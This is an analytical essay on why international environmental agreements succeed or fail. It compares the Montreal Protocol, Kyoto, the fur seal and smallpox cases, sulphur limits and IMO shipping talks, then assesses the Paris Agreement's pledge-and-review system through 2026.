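### The Kigali amendment and the ozone layer today

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs by 80–85% over about three decades, with later deadlines for poorer countries and trade restrictions from 2033 on countries outside the agreement. American chemical companies again had substitutes to sell. Despite its Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997, the US Senate approved the Kigali amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022.

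The amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the UN's weather agency, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere.

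The ozone layer's recovery is uneven from year to year. In September 2026 the ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the greater ozone loss to weather and said the long-term recovery was still on track.

Two gaps in the treaty are more worrying. The first is that its limits exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that industrial emissions are now holding back recovery. The second gap is that members rely on one another's reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, although countries reported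 almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

Countries also still report less HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, than instruments detect in the air. At their 2026 meeting, members encouraged one another to share data and asked for more research, but they could not agree on new measures against illegal trade or on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

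### Did the Montreal Protocol change what countries did?

In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the Montreal Protocol might be largely symbolic. Many countries had cut their CFC emissions substantially between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any cuts, and richer and freer countries had generally cut more. They argued that this pattern fitted countries acting separately in their own interest.

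The American cost estimates partly support them, because a government that gains 65 times its costs by acting alone has little need for a treaty. But the early cuts are ambiguous evidence, since companies knew from 1987 that limits were coming and may have made some of the reductions to prepare for them.

The evidence also stops in 1989, before the complete phase-out and before the fund existed. The treaty probably made the most difference after that, in countries such as China and India, where demand for refrigerators was growing fast and governments had less to gain from giving up CFCs. Without the trade rules and the fund, richer countries might well have stopped using CFCs anyway while production moved elsewhere.

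### Kyoto's limits and its weak penalty

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Community to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell emissions permits in the meantime. This rule resembles the one that Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou later recommended, but it had a serious flaw because each country had to agree to its own limit for the next period. Suppose a country exceeded its limit by 100 million tons and so had to make up 130 million. It could insist on a new limit at least 130 million tons looser than it would otherwise have accepted.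 It could also refuse a new limit altogether, or leave the treaty.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2012 they were about 18% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign emissions credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, and Canada paid no penalty. Barrett had warned before the treaty came into force that penalties for breaking the rules are worthless if members can leave freely. He thought the negotiators should have asked what kind of agreement they could enforce before arguing over targets.

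The treaty also gave reluctant countries bargaining power. It could take effect only if it included countries that had produced 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States refused to join, it could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

### What Kyoto did to emissions

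All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen reported in 2016. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with credits. As a group, the 36 emitted far less than the treaty allowed, but much of the surplus came from Russia, Ukraine and other countries whose heavy industry had collapsed before the treaty was signed.

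To find out what the treaty itself achieved, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it.

| Study | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) | Emissions at home fell about 7%, but emissions from making everything a country consumed did not fall |
| Almer and Winkler (2017) | Little evidence of any reduction by major emitters |
| Maamoun (2019) | Emissions fell about 7% |

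Almer and Winkler and, separately, Maamoun compared each member with a weighted average of countries without emissions limits, constructed to match that member's earlier emissions. Such comparisons depend heavily on which countries are included, and no country without limits closely resembled Germany or Japan.

Some of the members' emissions may have moved abroad. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2015 that Kyoto increased the carbon emitted in making members' imports from countries without emissions limits by about 8%.

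This effect is hard to separate from China's export boom, which followed its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and had many other causes. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked for the same shift among European manufacturers covered by the EU's carbon market and found no evidence of it. Together, the studies suggest that Kyoto reduced members' own emissions by between zero and several percent, and the world's by less. The Montreal Protocol did more for the climate, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. A UN assessment estimated that by 2010 the protocol was preventing about five times as much warming pollution each year as Kyoto's first limits were meant to prevent.

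### Fur seals: few countries and a share of the catch

By 1911 hunters had nearly wiped out the fur seals of the North Pacific. The United States and Russia owned most of the islands where the seals bred, while Canadian and Japanese crews shot them at sea, killing nursing mothers and losing many animals that sank. The United States, Britain (acting for Canada), Japan and Russia signed a treaty that banned hunting at sea. The Americans and Russians each gave Canada and Japan 15% of the skins they took on land, and Japan shared skins from its own small herd.

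The ban on hunting seals at sea produced enough extra skins to compensate every member. Suppose the American herd could supply 10,000 skins a year before the treaty and 20,000 after the herd recovered. The United States could give away 30% and still keep 14,000. With only four members, each knew that if it resumed hunting at sea, the others would too. The treaty also discouraged outsiders by barring skins caught at sea from members' markets. The herd on the American islands grew from about 200,000 in 1912 to more than a million in the 1930s. Japan withdrew in 1941, and the four governments agreed on a similar treaty in 1957.

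### Smallpox: the last country decides

Smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. A country could eliminate the disease at home, but it had to keep vaccinating travellers and children as long as the virus survived anywhere. The full benefit therefore depended on the last country to eliminate the disease, which was Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977.

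This changes the incentives. Suppose nine of ten countries have eliminated smallpox, and the tenth would have to spend 5 to gain 3. Each of the nine would save 1 by ending vaccination, or 9 in total, so they can easily afford to give the tenth the 2 it needs. Countries could still free ride by leaving others to fund the campaign, and in 1966 the World Health Organization's members approved its budget with only two votes more than it needed. But the whole campaign cost only about $300 million, and the countries that still had the disease paid roughly two thirds of that. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself.

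Emissions cuts are different because they add up, so nine countries can get most of the benefit without the tenth.

### Sulphur: promising what was already planned

In 1985, 21 countries agreed in Helsinki to reduce their sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, to 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. All of them did, and together they cut emissions by about half. Britain refused to sign but still reduced its emissions by about a third, which suggests that some of the signatories' cuts would have happened without the treaty.

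Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that members had made large cuts but that the treaty had no discernible effect on those cuts. Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta reached the same conclusion in 2011, using data on 30 European countries. Many governments were already switching to cleaner fuels or fitting filters to power plants, partly to protect their own forests and cities, and those governments were the most ready to sign.

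### Shipping: threats against cooperation

Ships cause nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a Net-Zero Framework that would have charged ships up to $380 for each ton they emitted above set limits. The United States had walked out of the talks, calling carbon pricing "blatantly unfair", according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that 63 countries voted for the plan.

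Shipowners could not have escaped the charge by registering their ships in countries that rejected the framework, because ports in member countries can inspect any ship that arrives. But the framework still needed a two-thirds majority for formal adoption.

Before that vote, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). In October 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed delaying the decision for a year. Countries voted 57 to 49 for the delay, with 21 abstaining, according to S&P Global.

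Free riders can penalise countries that cooperate, although theorists usually imagine penalties being used the other way round. A country that would gain 1 from the charge has no reason to support it if doing so brings sanctions that cost it 4. Nobody can say how many votes the threats of sanctions changed, since oil exporters opposed the charge anyway and some other governments worried about the cost of trade.

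Members met in London in the first week of December 2026 and again did not adopt the framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still backed the framework's main features and blames a handful for the deadlock. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), he argued that forcing one at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules and checks.

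The members approved the outline of a weaker plan instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline leaves the new emissions limits undecided. It would also let companies that miss their limits invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into a fund that helps poorer countries. Talks on the text will resume in April 2027. If members adopt it, ships will have to comply from 2030 instead of 2028. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, has said it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

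### Does enforcement matter across other kinds of treaty?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to trade, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to improve results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to use enforcement mechanisms more widely, including in environmental treaties.

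Trade treaties may succeed because a country can retaliate with tariffs against the offender alone, which it can't do by emitting more. Governments may also accept strict enforcement mainly when they already expect to comply, in which case adding penalties to a treaty they dislike would only drive them away. The finding is consistent with the history of Montreal and Kyoto, but it does not prove that a stronger penalty would have made Kyoto succeed. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* highlights another suggestion from the review, that successful treaties work more by changing norms than through long-term legal processes.

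### What the cases have in common

| | Countries that mattered | Did acting alone pay? | Cheap alternative or remedy | Penalty for outsiders | Payments to losers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur seals | 4 | No | Hunting on land | Import ban | Share of the skins | Herd recovered |
| Smallpox | All | Partly | Vaccine | None | Foreign aid | Disease eradicated |
| Sulphur | About 30 | Often | Cleaner fuel, filters | None | None | Large cuts, mostly planned already |
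| Ozone | A few producers, later all | Yes, for the US | Within a few years | Trade restrictions | Multilateral Fund | 99.5% phased out |
| Kyoto | A dozen or so large emitters | Not for the US, on estimates then | Few | None | Some, through credits | Small, disputed effect |
| Shipping | Large ports, fleets and oil exporters | Not for oil exporters | Still expensive | Charges at members' ports | Fund proposed | Not adopted |

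A small number of countries helps but is not essential, since smallpox and ozone eventually involved every country. A cheap alternative existed in all four cases where the problem shrank, and in neither of the other two. Penalties and payments seem most useful where some countries would otherwise lose by joining. The sulphur treaty needed neither because it required little that members had not already planned. The shipping case shows that success also depends on no powerful country trying to stop the others from cooperating, which is easy to overlook when a treaty succeeds.

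These conclusions rest on very few cases, and people remember treaties because they were spectacular successes or failures. Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements since 1800, including 736 amendments or protocols to other agreements. Most have attracted little study. Harstad points out that global climate treaties provide only two observations, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

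The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. Cheap substitutes lower the cost of joining, which makes penalties easier to accept and reduces the payments needed. The Montreal Protocol had substitutes, trade restrictions, a fund and an American government that gained by acting alone, so we can't tell from its success which of these a climate treaty could do without.

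## What has the Paris Agreement achieved?

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for a few dozen industrialised countries. In December 2015 nearly every government agreed in Paris to a looser arrangement. Members of the Paris Agreement aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country decides for itself how much to contribute.

### How pledge and review works

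The Paris Agreement uses a system that diplomats call pledge and review. Each country files a target, known as a nationally determined contribution. Every two years it reports on its emissions and progress, and experts and other governments examine the report. Every five years, governments take stock of their combined progress and each country files a new target, which should be more ambitious than the last. Countries have a legal duty to file targets and reports, but not to meet the targets. A committee can advise a country that falls behind, but cannot punish it.

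Harstad describes Paris as broad but shallow, because it has 195 signatories but their targets are not legally binding. He describes Kyoto as narrow but deep, because only 37 countries took on substantial binding cuts.

### How smaller promises can attract more members

In the simplest treaty models, members choose the abatement that is best for them jointly, so each counts the others' gains as fully as its own. Harstad argues that countries setting their own targets will give the others' gains some weight, but less than their own. A government can't be sure that the others will ratify the treaty or comply with it, so to reduce the risk of failure, it may promise a little more than it would like. When every country does this, the agreement becomes more valuable, and each has a reason to promise slightly more again.

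Harstad calls the weight on other members' payoffs *w*. In the ten-country game where each unit of abatement costs more than the last, each of *m* members abates *w*(*m* − 1) units. With a fixed number of members, a lower weight means less abatement. But membership also costs less, so larger coalitions are stable, up to a limit of 1 + 2/*w* members.

| Weight on other members' payoffs | Largest stable coalition | Abatement by each member | World's gain |
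| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| 2/9 | 10 | 2 | 160 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 0.9 | 77 |

In the first three rows every member abates 2 units, because the larger membership makes up for the lower weight. A treaty that makes modest demands on all ten countries therefore achieves more than three times as much as a demanding one that only three will join. Harstad credits this result to *Modesty May Pay!*, a 2008 paper by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus. Once every country has joined, lowering the weight further only reduces abatement. Even the best result in the table is well below the 405 that full cooperation would bring.

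A demanding treaty achieves more than a modest one if enough countries would join it anyway. EU members, for example, cannot easily leave a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. If six of the ten countries were committed in this way and bargained over everyone's targets, they would abate 5 units each and raise the world's payoff by 195. If only four were committed, the gain would be 90. Harstad suggests that the world moved toward the case with fewer committed countries between 1997 and 2015. More emerging economies had become important to the climate, and some of Kyoto's members would no longer accept binding limits. This could explain why governments changed their approach, though two treaties are not enough to test this explanation.

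Modest promises are also easier to keep. Suppose ten countries each promise 2 units and threaten to stop for good if anyone cheats. They can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.11, compared with 0.5 if they promise the ideal 9 units. Countries can only respond to cheating they detect, which is one reason the agreement requires reports. If half of breaches went unnoticed, the required discount factor would rise from 0.11 to 0.2. Governments had filed 140 first reports by November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft declaration from that month's climate summit.

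### Do pledges leave the dilemma as it was?

Critics doubt that self-chosen targets change anyone's incentives. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Harstad quotes, called voluntary commitments "an inadequate response to the climate change challenge". Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer warned in 2016 that many governments would be tempted to use the treaty's vagueness to do less.

In the original ten-country game, a country that pledges a cut and makes it is 4 worse off than one that pledges nothing, and there is no penalty for breaking a pledge. Self-interested governments would therefore pledge only what they already planned to do. The five-year cycle might even give countries that expect to raise their targets repeatedly a reason to start low.

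Harstad's result depends on governments giving some weight to other members' gains, and his model doesn't measure how much weight they give. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a version of pledge and review in the laboratory in 2016. Reviewing one another's promises led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed. Governments may care more about their reputations than anonymous players do, but the experiment is a reason not to judge the Paris Agreement by its pledges.

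Fritsch reports a different objection from Gardiner, who calls the treaty "deeply flawed" because it does not deal with the conflict between generations. Review by other governments is a weak remedy for that conflict, because all the reviewers answer to people alive now. Governments have little reason to criticise one another for delay if their voters would rather leave the burden to later generations.

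### Can early movers make it easier for the rest?

The political scientist Thomas Hale argued in 2020 that free riding is not the main obstacle. He proposed "catalytic cooperation", in which a few willing countries act first and make it cheaper or more attractive for others to follow. This works only if cutting emissions brings a country some private benefit, such as cleaner air, if some countries are keener to act than others, and if each country's action makes the next one's easier.

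Suppose each of ten countries can make one emissions cut, which is worth 1 to every country. The first cut costs 5, and each cut lowers the cost of the next by 0.5. Each country also gets private benefits from its own cut, worth 4.2 to the first country, 3.8 to the second, and so on down to 0.6. The first country gains 0.2 by cutting alone. The second then faces a cost of 4.5 and gains 0.3, and eventually all ten cut emissions without a binding treaty. If costs didn't fall, the second country would lose 0.2 by cutting, so only the first would act. If the first country's private benefits were 3.8 instead of 4.2, no country would cut.

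Under these conditions, self-chosen targets make sense, because a strict treaty might scare off reluctant countries before costs have fallen. Solar power fits these conditions well. Germany subsidised it heavily from 2000, when it was expensive, and the demand helped manufacturers, increasingly in China, to cut costs for everyone. An oil exporter doesn't fit, because cheaper solar panels abroad reduce its income. Emissions cuts that stay expensive however many countries make them don't fit either.

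### Temperatures, pledges and emissions

Projections of future warming have fallen since 2015. The table shows how much warming the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected by 2100.

| | When countries adopted the treaty | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If current policies continue | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| If countries meet their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

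The ten-year comparison is rough because UNEP's methods have changed, as IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* notes. The latest estimate for pledges is worse than the previous year's because the United States left the treaty and UNEP revised its figures for past emissions, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). If countries also met their net-zero targets, most of which are due around mid-century, warming would be about 2.1°C.

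Countries have been slow to file their latest targets, which were due in February 2025. Only 60 members had filed them when UNEP prepared its report that autumn, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. By 18 November 2026, 167 had done so, but UNEP found that the targets filed since its 2025 report had made a negligible difference to projected warming. This fits Harstad's picture of a treaty with many members and small promises.

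UNEP compared the pledges with two possible emissions paths. One has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C. On the other, warming reaches 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The figures come from UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| Cut in world emissions from 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
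| If countries meet their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Direct removal currently costs more than $240 a ton, so removing all of it this way would cost over $75 trillion. Forests and other methods may be cheaper, but people who did not cause the emissions would still pay most of the cost, as Gardiner's account of generations predicts.

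A separate UN review of 154 countries' plans, which covered 71% of world emissions, found that they would reduce world emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035, or 9% if countries also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* compares this with the cut of roughly 60% that scientists consider necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C.

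Global emissions are rising more slowly than before but have not clearly begun to fall. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.4–1.1%, but lower emissions from land, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset this. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that total emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued for another decade, emissions would now be about 9% higher. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

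### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

Projected warming has fallen since before the Paris Agreement, but the fall doesn't measure what the treaty achieved, because nobody knows what governments would have done without it. Researchers can't compare members with outsiders, as they tried to do for Kyoto, because nearly every country joined. The draft declaration at the 2026 summit nevertheless included the claim that the agreement "is working", and compared expected warming of 2.6°C with more than 4°C "according to some projections" made before the treaty.

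Cheaper technology is the main alternative explanation for the improvement. UNEP notes that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than expected. A country that builds solar farms because they are the cheapest source of electricity would probably have built them without the agreement. Some of the improvement may also reflect earlier forecasts that were too pessimistic.

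Technology and policy are hard to separate, however, because subsidies and regulations helped to make solar power cheap. The treaty may have encouraged governments to adopt such policies and companies to invest. According to Fritsch, many commentators thought its real purpose was to persuade investors that the era of fossil fuels was ending. Countries with net-zero targets now produce about 70% of world emissions, compared with none in 2015. But Fritsch also cites a 2023 UN report that found governments still planned to produce twice as much fossil fuel as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. German solar subsidies and much of the fall in solar prices also came before 2015.

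Projected warming is 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under the pledges. The difference may be small because governments pledge little more than they already intend to do, as the critics expected, or because they adopted many of their current policies to meet earlier pledges. The treaty probably deserves some credit, since countries had to prepare plans and defend them in public, but there is no good evidence that it caused most of the change.

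### The United States leaves again

The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, under Donald Trump, and rejoined three months later under Joe Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the reduction in projected warming.

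In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin both. American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

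No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the second American withdrawal took effect, though Argentina's government had talked of leaving. More than a hundred members filed new targets between autumn 2025 and November 2026, when they knew that the United States was leaving or had left. As after the American rejection of Kyoto, there was little sign of others giving up in response, which suggests that most targets reflect what governments want to do anyway, whether for the climate or for domestic reasons. But a country can also respond by staying in the treaty and setting weaker targets. This may partly explain why the new targets are weak, though many countries' targets were weak before the Americans left.

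### The court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on countries' legal obligations on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges agreed unanimously that countries have only limited freedom to choose their Paris targets. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the targets must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

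The court also held that every country has a general duty to take care not to cause significant harm to the climate. Leaving the Paris Agreement does not end this duty. A country that breaches the duty may have to change its behaviour, and may have to compensate others if they can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and their losses.

The court's opinion gives small countries a legal argument they lacked, but it does not give anyone the power to enforce it. The opinion is not binding, and the court can decide a dispute only between countries that accept its authority. Neither China nor the United States accepts its authority for disputes in general. In the ten-country game, a country saves 4 by not cutting emissions. If it had a one in ten chance of paying compensation, the compensation would have to exceed 40 for cutting to be the better choice. The opinion may matter more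 in national courts, whose rulings governments find harder to ignore.

### Why the Antalya summit ended without a pact

The 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late. Governments agreed on 36 items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The items included rules for a two-year programme on climate finance, guidance on international carbon markets, and plans for a mechanism to support workers and communities as economies move away from fossil fuels. But governments did not agree on an overall declaration. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed Antalya Pact in the final hours.

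The draft pact reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for electricity to supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) points out that the draft did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels, although governments had agreed on such wording in Dubai in 2023. The EU said it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels in climate change and weakened earlier commitments.

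Many developing countries blamed the EU. Chatterjee and Kung, whose organisation campaigns for developing countries, report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact, though they thought it offered too little money and did too little about trade measures such as the EU's carbon border charge. Some accused richer countries of hypocrisy for demanding an end to fossil fuels while making deals to buy them. According to Chatterjee and Kung's unnamed sources, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported a plan for the transition, but groups that together include more than 100 developing countries did not support it.

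Panama and some small island states also wanted stronger language on fossil fuels, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave another account, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but that the EU then objected to the provisions on trade.

The outcome could be a failed game of chicken, in which both sides preferred a compromise to no pact but each expected the other to give way. Or the EU may have preferred no pact to a weak one. In either case, a determined minority can block a text because countries usually decide by consensus at these summits.

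The failure has little direct effect on emissions, because countries' existing targets still stand and the pact would not have bound any country to a stricter one. Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what their targets should contain, and postponed the subject to the next summit, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. This second failure was less noticed but may matter more for pledge and review. Countries use different base years and cover different gases and industries, so it is hard to tell whether one country's promise is more ambitious than another's.

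Some governments went ahead without a consensus. About 80 countries signed up to the 35% electricity target outside the formal talks, and others formed coalitions to plan their move away from fossil fuels. These groups fit Hale's approach, because willing countries don't have to wait for oil exporters to agree. But they will speed up the transition only if their members do more than they would have anyway, and the electricity target, like the Paris pledges, is voluntary.
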